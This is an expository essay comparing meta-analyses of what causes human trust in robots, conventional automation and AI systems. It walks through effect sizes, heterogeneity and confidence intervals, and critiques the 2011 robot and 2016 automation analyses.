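# Do the causes of trust differ between robots, conventional automation and AI systems?

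## What is being compared: trust, its causes and three kinds of machine

Trust in machines is a topic in human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with equipment. Research on it goes back at least to the 1970s, when the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust may govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other. Laboratory experiments followed, and since 2011 several teams have pooled the results of such experiments and of surveys to find out which causes of trust are strongest. They studied robots first, then automation in general, then artificial intelligence (AI).

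These teams' rankings do not match. People may trust a robot for different reasons than they trust an alarm or a chatbot, or the teams may have pooled different studies in different ways.

The answer matters in practice because people can trust a machine too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators at some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The designer of a care robot can rely on decades of research on autopilots only to the extent that trust has the same causes in both.

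### Trust and its antecedents

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For example, a driver with forty minutes to catch a ferry might follow a navigation app on unfamiliar roads. The driver is the trustor and the app is the trustee. The goal is to catch the ferry, the situation is uncertain because the driver doesn't know the roads, and the driver is vulnerable because a wrong turn would mean missing the ferry.

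An antecedent is a factor that comes before trust and raises or lowers it. The app's record of correct directions is one. The driver's past experience with such apps is another, and so is the hurry. (These three belong to the machine, the human and the surroundings, which is how most researchers in the field sort antecedents.)

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. For example, a driver with no other map may follow a navigation app without trusting it much, and an operator who trusts an automatic controller may not have time to switch it on.

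Other researchers define trust differently. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See describe this definition as the most widely used. Some studies count the behavior itself as trust. These differences complicate comparisons between machines. If robot researchers mostly ask for ratings while software researchers count how often people take advice, a factor could look stronger in one literature than in the other only because trust was measured differently.

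### Three overlapping classes of machine

The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a standard definition of automation as a device or system that partly or fully takes over a function that a human operator did or could do. This definition also covers robots and AI. *Conventional* automation is the narrower class of machines and programs that carry out such a function in a fixed way, without learning. Examples are a smoke alarm and a decision aid that applies rules its programmers wrote.

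A robot has a body that senses and acts in the physical world. The international vocabulary standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2021), defines it as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy to move about, handle things or position them. Autonomy here means doing the intended task based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. It does not require learning. The standard classes remotely operated arms as "robotic devices" rather than robots. Trust researchers have been less strict about requiring a physical body. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) accepted studies in which people met the robot only by virtual or augmented means.

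An AI system is software that infers, predicts, decides or generates content, usually by learning from data. In November 2023, members of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, approved a definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

A machine counts as a robot because it has a body and as an AI system because of how it produces its outputs, so it can be both. A home robot that recognizes faces with a trained model is both. A warehouse robot that follows a fixed program is a robot without AI, and a chatbot is an AI system without a body.

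The boundary between AI and conventional automation is also unclear. The OECD's list of typical AI techniques includes knowledge-based approaches, which often run on hand-written rules. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) excludes rule-based algorithms from AI because they cannot adapt and improve by learning. The same medical expert system could therefore count as AI in one review and as automation in another.

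There are reasons to expect trust to work differently across the three kinds of machine. Hancock and colleagues point out that robots move, that some have a human or animal shape, and that many act at a distance from the user. Yu argues that a capacity to learn brings AI closer to people, and to social roles, than earlier technology came. These reasons don't establish that trust differs. Hancock and colleagues wrote that any difference in trust between robots and other automation would have to be shown empirically, and that few if any direct comparisons existed.

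### How a meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. The analyst converts each result to an effect size, a measure on a common scale, and then averages the effect sizes.

Research on trust mostly reports effect sizes on two scales. Surveys typically yield a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things rise and fall together, such as people's ratings of a robot's reliability and their trust in it. Experiments typically yield a standardized difference, d, which is the gap between two groups' average trust divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. A variant, g, makes a small correction for small samples. Hancock and colleagues follow a convention that treats an r of .10 as small, .25 as medium and .40 as large. The corresponding values of d are .20, .50 and .80.

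Experiments and surveys support different conclusions about what causes trust. When an experimenter makes a robot fail more often and trust drops, the failures caused the drop. When a survey finds that people who trust a robot also rate it as reliable, the perceived reliability may have increased their trust, or their trust may have raised the ratings. Calling both failures and perceived reliability "antecedents" of trust tends to obscure this difference.

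To compare experiments with surveys, analysts convert one scale into the other. For two groups of equal size,

r = d / √(d² + 4)

Hancock and colleagues found an average d of 0.71 across 11 papers with experimental data. Converting this to a correlation with the formula r = d/√(d² + 4) gives r = .33. The average correlation across their ten papers with correlational data was similar, at .26.

*Converting from d to r to z* (Pustejovsky, 2014) shows that the right conversion formula depends on the design of the study, and that methodologists disagree about which correlation they want to estimate. The formula above gives the correlation between trust and group membership, whereas many surveys measure the correlation between trust and a factor that varies by degrees. Comparing a robot that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 99% of the time will also produce a larger d, and hence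 a larger r, than comparing 80% with 85%, even if reliability matters equally to both sets of participants.

Some analysts report ρ (rho), a correlation corrected for measurement error, because noise in questionnaires weakens correlations. The standard correction, which the chapter *Artifacts and Bias in Effect Sizes* traces to Charles Spearman in 1904, divides the observed r by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. ("Reliability" here means the consistency of a questionnaire, not how often a machine works.) An observed r of .30, with reliabilities of .80 and .90, becomes .30 / √.72, or about .35. Part of the difference between an r from one meta-analysis and a ρ from another therefore comes from the correction rather than the machines.

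Pooling then means taking a weighted average of the studies' effects. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the handbook that medical reviewers use, gives the usual weight as one divided by the square of a study's standard error, so that precise studies count for more. Suppose one study finds an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10, and a smaller study finds 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20. The weights are 100 and 25, and the pooled effect is (40 + 2.5) / 125 = 0.34. The analyst then puts a 95% confidence interval around the pooled effect. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true average.

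Studies can disagree even when the confidence interval around their average is narrow. Heterogeneity is variation between results beyond what chance in sampling would produce, and analysts often express it as I², the percentage of the variation that chance does not explain. For example, Yu's pooled ρ between trust and the quality of the information that an AI system gives is .37, with a confidence interval from .26 to .48. The 80% credibility interval, which estimates how widely the true effect ranges from one setting to another, runs from .04 to .70. Good information therefore goes with trust on average, but the relationship ranges from very weak to strong depending on the setting.

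When results vary like this, analysts look for moderators, which are features of the studies that change the size of the effect. The country or the way trust is measured might be a moderator. The question here is whether the type of machine (robot, conventional automation or AI system) is one too.

### Differences in level and differences in antecedents

"People trust robots differently from software" can mean that they trust robots more or less than software, which is a difference in level. It can also mean that a given factor has a larger effect on trust with one type of machine than with the other, which is a difference in antecedents. Statisticians call the second difference an interaction.

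In a hypothetical experiment, people receive advice from either a program or a robot. The advice is right 70% or 95% of the time, and they rate their trust from 0 to 100.

| Average trust | Program | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right 70% of the time | 40 | 50 |
| Advice right 95% of the time | 60 | 70 |

The robot earns ten points more in both rows. But better advice adds 20 points for the program and 20 for the robot. The level differs, and reliability does exactly the same work in both machines. Now change the robot's column:

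| Average trust | Program | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right 70% of the time | 40 | 45 |
| Advice right 95% of the time | 60 | 55 |

The program and the robot both average 50 across the two rows, so the level of trust is the same, but better advice adds 20 points for the program and only 10 for the robot. This difference in effect is an interaction, and a researcher who compared only the overall averages would miss it.

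The same distinction applies in medicine. Deeks and colleagues warn reviewers against confusing factors that predict an outcome with factors that change how well a treatment works. Smoking strongly predicts death within ten years, but that alone is no reason to think a drug will work differently in smokers.

It is easy to confuse a difference in level with an interaction. Yu reports that the strength of some antecedents depends on the form in which people meet the AI, and adds that this corresponds with a finding by Qin and colleagues that people appreciate AI more when it has a physical body. Greater appreciation is a difference in level, which is as consistent with the first table, where reliability has the same effect for both machines, as it is with an interaction.

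Even a real gap between two pooled effects can be misleading, because d depends on the spread of the scores. Suppose more reliable advice raises trust by 20 points for both a program and a robot, but the standard deviation of trust is 25 for the program and 40 for the robot. Then d is 0.80 for the program and 0.50 for the robot, so reliability looks weaker for the robot only because people differ more in how much they trust it. Rankings are even cruder, since reliability can fall from first to third without any change in its own effect if the effects of two other factors grow stronger.

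### Three kinds of evidence

Comparing separate meta-analyses, one on robots and another on automation or AI, is the easiest way to look for an interaction because the papers already exist, but it is also the weakest. The literature searches covered different years and followed different rules. Hancock and colleagues included studies published from 1996 to 2010 and deliberately excluded research on decision aids, so any comparison with software requires another paper. Yu's search ran to April 2023. Besides the machines, two such collections also differ in their participants, questionnaires, statistics, and how used people are to the technology.

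Splitting one dataset by type of machine is better, because the same search, coding scheme and corrections then apply to every group. Yu, for example, gathered 592 effect sizes from 120 studies of trust in AI and sorted them by whether people met a robot, a virtual character or plain software. Confounding is still a problem. Deeks and colleagues stress that such comparisons are observational, since nobody assigns participants at random to one study or another. In their example, the success of a bone marrow transplant probably depends on the patient's age, but it might seem to depend on the age of the sibling who donates, because siblings tend to be close in age.

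This problem also arises in trust research. If robot studies take place mainly in laboratories and software studies mainly online, the settings may cause what looks like a difference between machines. Yu found a pooled effect of .40 for AI performance in offline studies and .21 in online ones, though the confidence intervals overlap. A factor may also be statistically significant for software but not for robots only because there are fewer robot studies, so Deeks and colleagues insist on testing the difference between the groups directly.

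The strongest evidence comes from experiments that vary both the machine and the factor. Researchers randomly assign people to the four cells of a table like those above and check whether the effect of reliability differs between the columns. Participants, questionnaire and task are then the same for both machines. Deeks and colleagues rate differences seen within studies as more reliable than differences between sets of studies, and as even more convincing when several studies repeat them.

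Such experiments need many more participants to estimate the difference between two effects than to estimate either effect alone, and they use one particular robot to represent all robots. They are also easy to mistake for a simpler design, in which researchers swap the program for a robot and hold reliability fixed. That design fills only one row of the table, so it can show that people trust the robot more, but not whether reliability matters more for one machine than for the other.

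## 2011: robots and the three categories of causes

Hancock and colleagues, a team from two universities and the Army Research Laboratory, were the first to rank the causes of trust with numbers. They studied robots for the US Army, and they report that soldiers' trust in robots varied greatly at the time. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. Another system, SWORD, went to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

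Earlier reviews of trust in robots had only described the evidence in words. Hancock's team pooled it statistically and published the results twice in 2011, first in a journal article and then in a longer Army report, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011). The report lists every effect that went into the averages, and several of the averages look rather different when the individual effects are visible.

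### The search

The team searched library databases, the Army laboratory's technical reports and Google Scholar for work on robots and trust. They also asked experts from the military, industry and universities to suggest studies the search had missed, choosing experts who were willing and available.

Before calculating anything, the team used the experts' advice and the existing literature to list factors that might affect trust in a robot. They then searched again, pairing "robot" and "trust" with 21 more terms, such as "false alarm", "workload" and "culture", until they found no new papers.

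This produced 168 articles. The team dropped 78 about trust in something other than a robot, 42 that contained no data, and 29 that had data but did not measure trust as an outcome or gave too few numbers to calculate an effect, which left 19. (In the journal article, 29 is the number of empirical papers the team collected, not the number it rejected.) Ten papers supplied 69 correlations, 11 studies supplied 47 experimental effects, and four papers supplied both.

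Hancock and colleagues excluded research on decision aids (programs that advise a user) because these differ from robots in how they move, sense and act. They suspected that robots' mobility, lifelike form and action at a distance might affect trust too, but wrote that this "would need to be demonstrated empirically". In the Army report, they also cited roboticists who argue that researchers should study robots separately because robots add uncertainty and vulnerability that automation lacks. The team also offered an alternative, which is to assume that trust in robots and trust in automation are basically alike until evidence shows otherwise.

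The Army report uses Lee and See's definition of trust, which requires the person who trusts to be vulnerable. The studies rarely met that condition. Almost all of them asked people to rate their trust once, after a single encounter, and no participant had to trust a machine with their life. Hancock and colleagues say the data are only a weak guide to what soldiers do in the real world.

### The three categories

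The team sorted the factors into three categories, human, robot and environment, each with two subcategories. Earlier writers had suggested looking at all three, so the scheme came from the literature and the experts rather than from the data. The table below separates the factors that the pooled studies covered from those that the team named but found no usable data on.

| Category | Subcategory | Factors with data | Factors without data |
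|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Ability | attention and engagement | expertise, competence, prior experience, workload, awareness of the situation, compliance with the robot |
| Human | Characteristics | personality, attitudes toward robots, comfort with robots, demographics | self-confidence, propensity to trust |
| Robot | Performance | reliability, dependability, predictability, level of automation, behavior | failure rate, false alarms |
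| Robot | Attributes | human likeness, personality, type, proximity, adaptability | none |
| Environment | Team collaboration | culture, membership of the same group, communication | shared understanding of the task |
| Environment | Task | type of task | complexity, multitasking |

More than a third of the factors had no data, and most of those were in the human category. The pooled result for human factors therefore could not reflect people's experience, self-confidence or general readiness to trust.

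Some boundaries are also unclear. The team puts demographics under ability when describing the scheme, but under characteristics when listing the studies. It classes adaptability as an attribute, alongside a robot's looks, though adaptability could just as well be part of how well the robot works.

### Two sets of averages

The team kept correlations and experiments apart. These are the averages for the correlations, where "participants" is the total across studies:

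| Correlational data | Studies | Participants | Average r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 10 | 1,228 | .26 | .21 to .31 |
| Robot | 8 | 882 | .24 | .16 to .31 |
| Robot: performance | 5 | 607 | .34 | .25 to .43 |
| Robot: attributes | 5 | 686 | .03 | −.09 to .15 |
| Human | 7 | 727 | .09 | .00 to .19 |
| Environment | 4 | 645 | .11 | .02 to .20 |

And these are the experiments. The last column converts each d to r, so that the two tables can be compared.

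| Experimental data | Studies | Participants | Average d | 95% confidence interval for d | Converted to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 11 | 1,567 | .71 | .53 to .89 | .33 |
| Robot | 8 | 1,119 | .67 | .48 to .85 | .32 |
| Robot: performance | 2 | 554 | .71 | not given | .33 |
| Robot: attributes | 8 | 1,119 | .47 | .28 to .65 | .23 |
| Human | 2 | 202 | −.02 | not given | −.01 |
| Environment | 5 | 609 | .47 | .23 to .71 | .23 |

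(In both tables the average for all factors is higher than the average for any of the three categories. This can happen because a study that covers several categories counts once in the total but again in each category.)

Hancock and colleagues conclude that trust depends most on the robot, especially its performance, and moderately on the environment. They find little evidence that human factors affect trust. They consider these results encouraging because designers can change a robot more easily than they can change its users.

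Performance has the largest estimate in both tables, at .33 in the experiments and .34 in the correlations once both are on the same scale. Attributes rank last in the correlations, at .03, but tie with the environment for second place in the experiments, at .23. A designer who read only the correlational table would therefore ignore a robot's appearance and proximity, even though the experiments give reason to take them seriously.

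The studies also disagree a lot, which the averages don't show. The team calculated that sampling error accounts for about 3% of the variation among the performance correlations, and for less than half of the variation in every group they checked. They cite 75% as the usual sign that studies agree, but add that a small number of studies can also produce low values.

### Why attributes change rank

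The experiments and surveys looked at different attributes, so the difference in method may not fully explain the change in rank. Of the 22 correlations for attributes, 14 concern human likeness, but none of the 20 experimental effects do. Only the experiments covered proximity, which accounts for four of their effects. All four are positive, from 0.37 to 1.45, meaning that people gave higher trust ratings to a robot that was physically present than to one they saw remotely.

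Another 14 of the experimental effects concern the type of robot and range from −0.94 to 1.20. Some seem to compare a robot with a person. In one study, both American and Chinese participants trusted a robot more than a human partner. In another, people trusted a human operator more than a robot with no apparent operator. These comparisons show whether people trust a robot more or less than a person, but not which features of a robot make people trust it.

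Many of the correlations also come from one dissertation, *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), which supplies 26 of the 69 overall and 15 of the 22 for attributes. Its participants searched a simulated office building with unmanned ground vehicles, helped by two aids that they believed to be humans, similar robots or different robots. The 15 attribute correlations average almost exactly zero. The other seven, from four studies, have an unweighted average of .28, slightly higher than the experimental estimate. The low rank of attributes among the correlations therefore depends heavily on one dissertation.

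Some of those 15 may not describe robots. Twelve are labelled "anthropomorphism", and an appendix to Ross's dissertation correlates trust with participants' scores on a questionnaire called the Anthropomorphic Tendencies Scale. If the 12 come from that appendix, they measure how readily a person sees human qualities in things, which is a human characteristic and belongs in a different row of the table.

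### The near-zero result for human factors

The experimental estimate for human factors, −.02, is based on two studies. Cory Kidd's 2003 master's thesis found practically no difference in trust between men and women (0.01). Scopelliti and colleagues (2005) found that young adults trusted robots more than older adults did, which the team recorded as −0.88, a large effect by their own convention. The two values average −.02 only if Kidd's study gets about 97% of the weight, which is hard to reconcile with the usual method.

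The minus sign is also arbitrary, because there is no natural way to decide whether to subtract the old from the young or the reverse. The team faced the same choice with national culture, which they count as part of the environment, and there the effects were positive whichever country trusted robots more. Americans trusted robots more than Chinese participants did in two studies, and Chinese participants trusted them more than Germans did in a third. If the team had treated age the same way, −0.88 would have become +0.88, which is larger than the average effect for the robot.

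The 17 correlations for human factors have a similar problem. They range from −.52 to .77, and seven are either strongly positive or strongly negative. Their average is .09 partly because these strong results cancel out, so it doesn't show that a typical human factor is unrelated to trust.

Hancock and colleagues write in the text that the confidence intervals for both human and environmental factors include zero, but in their table the interval for human factors starts at .00 and the one for environmental factors starts at .02. They attribute the weak results to the small number of studies and warn against reading them as proof that people's characteristics are unimportant. That warning seems right, and if anything too mild, because the 2011 data can't rank human factors.

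### Decision aids among the robots

The .34 for performance relies on two sources in which nobody used a robot, although its close match with the .33 looks like the project's firmest result.

The first is a 2004 article by Biros, Daly and Gunsch, which supplies five of the 19 correlations for robot performance (.48, .57, .68, .68 and .69). The Army report lists this article both among the pooled studies and among those left out because they concern automation. The article apparently describes the same experiment as Daly's 2002 master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*. In the thesis, 40 Air Force students and cadets directed simulated aircraft from the position of a weapons director on a radar plane. A program recommended moves, which participants could accept or replace with their own. The program was the kind of decision aid that the team meant to exclude.

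The thesis contains the same five values, to two decimals. Four of them relate trust to how predictable or dependable participants found the program. Participants rated trust, predictability and dependability on the same questionnaire. The fifth, which the team lists under "level of automation", appears to be the correlation between trust and the share of recommendations that people accepted. Lee and See treat such reliance as a result of trust rather than a cause.

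The second source is a survey of airline pilots, and it supplies the largest correlation in the collection, .86. The team credits it to a 1998 article by Tenney, Rogers and Pew, whose 1995 NASA report, *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*, also contains a correlation of .86. For that report, they asked 132 pilots to rank 11 attributes, such as "dependable" and "simple", by how much each contributes to good automation, and then to rank the same attributes for trustworthy automation. The two average rankings were very similar, with a correlation of .86. If this is the number that the team pooled, it shows that pilots barely distinguish good automation from trustworthy automation, not that they trust a machine more when it performs better.

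Without these two sources, the correlations for performance come from three studies. Their simple averages are −.44, .20 and .03, which would give no reason to rank performance first.

The experimental estimate is stronger because it doesn't depend on either source, but it has limits too. In Ross's experiments, more reliable aids earned more trust, with an average d of 0.71 over nine comparisons. Ross set the reliability of the aids, so the results are evidence that reliability affects trust. However, the aids gave advice about a simulated search, and some participants believed theirs were human. The other study, by Tsui and colleagues (2010), has an average d of 0.74, but it tested movement speed, which the team coded as robot "behaviors". People mostly trusted slower movements more than faster ones. Ross's dissertation is therefore the only evidence in the experimental estimate that a robot's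 reliability affects trust.

This makes the 2011 figures awkward to use for robots in a comparison with conventional automation. If later researchers find that performance matters about equally for trust in both, some of that agreement may come from comparing automation with automation.

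## 2014 to 2016: conventional automation set beside robots

Hancock and colleagues had few robot studies to work with and had left open whether people trust robots for different reasons than they trust other automation. In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker note that a large body of research on conventional automation already existed when organizations were only starting to use robots in significant numbers.

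Several members of the 2011 team therefore turned to automation. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2014), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Schaefer, Billings and colleagues aimed to review the evidence on automation and compare it with the robot findings. They reasoned that automation is a key part of any robot, so the causes of trust in automation should help to explain trust in robots. This assumes that the two share at least some causes of trust, which the comparison would have to check.

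Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016) then published a journal article with the same main title. They pooled 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies, while the robot analysis had used 11 and 10 studies respectively. Schaefer, Chen and Hancock worked on all three projects, and the 2016 article again sorts the factors into human, machine and environment. Its results are therefore easier to compare with those from 2011 than an unrelated team's would be.

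### The averages side by side

| | Robots (2011) | Automation (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations: all factors | .26 | .34 |
| Correlations: machine | .24 | .41 |
| Correlations: human | .09 | .16 |
| Correlations: environment | .11 | too few to pool |
| Experiments: all factors | .71 | .48 |
| Experiments: machine | .67 | .53 |
| Experiments: human | −.02 | .49 |
| Experiments: environment | .47 | too few to pool |

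(The experimental figures are d for robots and g for automation. In a study of 40 people g is only about 2% smaller than d, so the difference in scale hardly matters.)

The machine category is the one most strongly related to trust in both robots and automation, in correlational and experimental studies alike. Either paper's results would therefore lead someone improving an alarm or a robot to start with the machine itself.

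The effect sizes differ more. In the correlations, machine factors are more strongly related to trust in automation (.41) than to trust in robots (.24). In the experiments, their effect is larger for robots (.67) than for automation (.53), or .32 and .26 after conversion to r. The experiments therefore count against the conclusion that machine factors matter more for automation.

The overall .71 and .48 concern how much trust changes with these factors, so they don't show that people trust robots more than automation.

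Environmental effects on trust can't be compared between robots and automation, because Schaefer, Chen and colleagues found too few of them for automation. This is surprising, since automation has the larger literature, but it may partly reflect how the category is defined. Of the 19 environmental effects that Hancock and colleagues list for robots, 17 concern culture, group membership or communication, and only two concern the task. They count workload as a human factor, although it depends heavily on the task. If the 2016 team used the same definitions, an experiment that gave people more to do while they used an automated aid would add nothing to the environment category.

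### The contrast in human factors

The largest gap in the table is in the experimental results for human factors, which are −.02 for robots and .49 for automation. This suggests that who the user is strongly affects trust in automation but has no effect on trust in robots.

The robot figure can't support that conclusion, because it averages only two studies, one of gender (.01) and one of age (−.88). The age effect is an average of three comparisons, which range from −.39 to −1.33. Its minus sign is arbitrary, and the two studies are weighted very unevenly. Making the age effect positive and weighting the studies equally would raise the robot average to about .45, which would remove most of the contrast with automation's .49, though two studies are too few for .45 to be a good estimate either.

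The two figures may also cover different human factors. Both robot studies compared demographic groups, and neither varied training, expertise or workload, which are also human factors. An employer can change at least the first two. A fair comparison would test how the same human factor, such as hours of training, affects trust in both kinds of machine.

The correlations differ much less, at .09 for robots and .16 for automation. For these figures, the human category includes people's attitudes and personality, on which the 2011 team had data from seven studies.

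### Testing the gap in machine factors

The gap between .24 and .41 for machine factors looks more solid. The robot figure, .24, comes from eight studies, and Hancock and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for it, .16 to .31, excludes .41. How convincing this is depends on how they calculated the interval.

The average is uncertain partly because of sampling error and partly because of heterogeneity, since studies use different robots, tasks and questionnaires. Even with very large samples, another eight studies would therefore give a different average.

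Hancock and colleagues put the total variance among the eight results at .21, and the part that comes from sampling error at .01. Their interval matches a calculation that uses only the .01:

standard error = √(.01 / 8) = .035

95% interval = .24 ± 1.96 × .035, or .17 to .31

(The small difference from the published .16 probably comes from rounding.) Using the total variance instead gives a much wider interval:

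standard error = √(.21 / 8) = .162

95% interval = .24 ± 1.96 × .162, or −.08 to .56

This interval contains automation's .41, and it also contains zero.

The published interval is appropriate for describing the eight robot studies themselves, but comparing robots in general with automation in general requires the wider interval. Similarly, an inspector who tests every pupil in eight schools knows the average for those schools exactly, but if schools differ a lot, that average is still a poor guide to the average for the country.

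The same calculation is possible for every row that has enough robot studies:

| | Robots | Published interval | Interval with total variance | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations: all factors | .26 | .21 to .31 | .03 to .49 | .34 |
| Correlations: machine | .24 | .16 to .31 | −.08 to .56 | .41 |
| Correlations: human | .09 | .00 to .19 | −.19 to .37 | .16 |
| Experiments: all factors | .71 | .53 to .89 | .41 to 1.01 | .48 |
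| Experiments: machine | .67 | .48 to .85 | .40 to .94 | .53 |

Going by the published intervals, robots differ from automation in three of the five rows. With the wider intervals they differ in none.

The calculation assumes that the robot studies are independent, equally weighted draws from all the robot studies that someone might have run. It uses the multiplier 1.96, which suits large collections of studies. For eight studies, 2.36 is more accurate and widens the interval to −.14 to .62. The calculation also treats automation's .41 as exact, although it is an estimate.

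Dropping the last assumption makes the result even less certain. If the 16 automation studies vary as much as the robot studies do, the standard error of the difference is √(.21/8 + .21/16), or about .20. The interval around the difference of .17 then runs from −.22 to .56, so machine factors could matter far more for automation, equally for both, or somewhat more for robots. The test gives no good evidence that robots and automation differ, but it doesn't show that they are alike. With the same variance, the interval around .24 would exclude .41 only with about 28 robot studies, even if the .41 were exact.

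### How the weights change the comparison

Readers can check the .24 against the individual effects in the 2011 Army report. Hancock and colleagues gave more weight to more precise results. When true effects differ this much between studies, the usual advice is to weight the studies almost equally, because even a large study of one unusual robot only measures the effect for that robot.

Averaging the effects within each study, and then across studies, gives these results:

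| Correlations | Robots, as published | Robots, studies weighted equally | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | .24 | .37 | .41 |
| Human | .09 | .21 | .16 |

The gap in machine factors shrinks from .17 to .04. The order reverses for human factors, so the user now seems to matter slightly more for robots than for conventional automation. Both shifts occur although nothing about the machines changed between the two robot columns.

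The variance among the eight study averages is also lower, at .11 rather than the published .21. The z transformation, which stretches large correlations, raises it to .22, so the published figure may be on that scale. With a variance of .11, the 95% interval around .37 runs from .14 to .60, which is narrower than before and excludes zero but still contains .41.

### Mixed collections

Another reason .37 and .41 are so close is that two of the eight "robot" studies, the experiment with a decision aid on a simulated radar plane and the survey of airline pilots, concern conventional automation. Their averages, .62 and .86, are the third highest and highest of the eight. Without them, the equally weighted average for robots falls to .25, and most of the gap with automation returns. The interval for the remaining six studies runs from .03 to .47 and just includes .41.

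The automation collection may include robot studies. Schaefer, Chen and colleagues wrote that they were expanding the robot research "to include all of automation interaction", and they list human–robot interaction among the article's keywords. They may have added automation studies to the robot studies, or applied the same method to a new set.

The 2011 analysis had 69 correlations and the 2016 analysis had 63, so the newer set can't be the old one with automation added, unless the team dropped or merged some of the old effects. The experimental comparisons rose from 47 to 164, so the newer set could include all 47 robot comparisons from 2011.

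Any overlap between the two sets of studies would hide part of a real difference between their averages. For example, if robot studies averaging .25 had a fifth of the weight in automation's average of .41, the remaining studies would average (.41 − .2 × .25) / .8, or .45. A small gap between the two averages is therefore weak evidence that the causes of trust are the same.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

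*Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) came out between the two automation papers and organizes the same field differently. It reviews 127 studies from 101 papers dated January 2002 to June 2013. Each study was an experiment in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and each measured how trust, or behavior related to trust, varied with another factor. The review covers far more studies than the 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled at most 46, but it doesn't average their effects, so it provides no ranking to compare with the figures above.

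Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation, regardless of the system or situation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust depends on what the person has learned from experience with the system. For the driver with a ferry to catch, a wariness of gadgets would lower dispositional trust, the hurry and unfamiliar roads would affect situational trust, and the app's past directions would shape learned trust.

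The layers cut across the 2011 categories:

| Factor | Category in 2011 | Layer it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Human | Dispositional |
| Workload | Human | Situational |
| Prior experience with the system | Human | Learned |
| Reliability | Machine | Learned |
| Type of task | Environment | Situational |

The human category includes factors from all three layers, which is another reason to be careful with a single average for human factors, whether −.02 or .49. A lasting trait, a temporarily high workload and long practice are unlikely to affect trust in the same way, and a designer would respond differently to each.

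Classing reliability under learned trust also suggests that its effect depends on how much of the aid's performance a person has seen. If one aid is right 90% of the time and another 60%, then after a single recommendation, 90% of the people with the better aid and 60% of those with the worse one have received correct advice. Most people in both groups have had the same experience, so their trust can't differ much. After ten recommendations, the better aid has made one error on average and the worse aid four, and almost everybody with the worse aid has seen at least one error.

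The measured effect of reliability should therefore grow with the length of the experiment, at least at first. The three categories don't separate short experiments from long ones, so a study with one recommendation and a study with ten both count as evidence on machine performance. Differences in length could easily produce a false difference between machines. Almost all the robot studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust once, after one interaction. If people in automation experiments typically spent longer with their systems, reliability would look more important for automation even if it affected trust in robots the same way.

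Hancock and colleagues recognized part of this problem, writing that research had mostly looked at trust at one moment rather than at how it develops. The gap persisted for years, and not only for robots. In *The More You Know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus and colleagues (2019) wrote that the way trust builds up and changes during use was still not fully understood.

Hoff and Bashir also identify environmental conditions that change how closely reliance follows trust. For example, Daly's radar-plane experiment, which supplied some of the misplaced correlations in the robot collection, varied both how far participants could trust the program and how much work they had to do. Participants who trusted the program more also used it more, but the results suggest that a heavy task load weakened this relationship. Daly also cites a 1996 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which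 people used automated aids more as checking unreliable information became more demanding, however reliable the information was.

A busy operator may therefore accept a machine's advice because they have no time to check it. The 2011 scheme includes workload as a cause of trust, but not as something that changes how people act on their trust. If robot operators are busier than the users of a desktop decision aid, a researcher who measures trust by how often people accept advice could mistake the difference in workload for a difference between the machines.

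## 2021: the robot analysis repeated with a decade of new studies

The earlier averages drew on too few robot studies to show whether human factors really matter less for trust in robots than for trust in automation. A larger set of studies could help settle the question.

Peter Hancock, who had led the 2011 team, returned to the question with four new co-authors. In *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), Hancock, Kessler and colleagues used the earlier robot meta-analysis as the basis for an extended one, which took in all the qualifying articles available by then, and compared the two sets of results. (The article went online in 2020, so some researchers cite it by that year.)

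### Which antecedents became significant

Hancock, Kessler and colleagues report that several more antecedents now have a statistically significant effect on trust, and that each of the three categories contains some. They call the third category context rather than environment. Zafrani (2022), in *Between Fear and Trust*, a doctoral thesis on older adults and assistive robots, lists the main changes:

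| Antecedent | Robots in 2011 | Robots in 2021, according to Zafrani |
|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | largest average | still among the strongest |
| Robot attributes | near zero in correlations, moderate in experiments | among the strongest |
| Personality, comfort with robots | some data, averaged with other human factors | significant |
| Expertise | no usable data | significant |
| Culture | some data, counted as environment | significant |
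| Performance expectancy | not on the list | significant |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | not on the list | significant |

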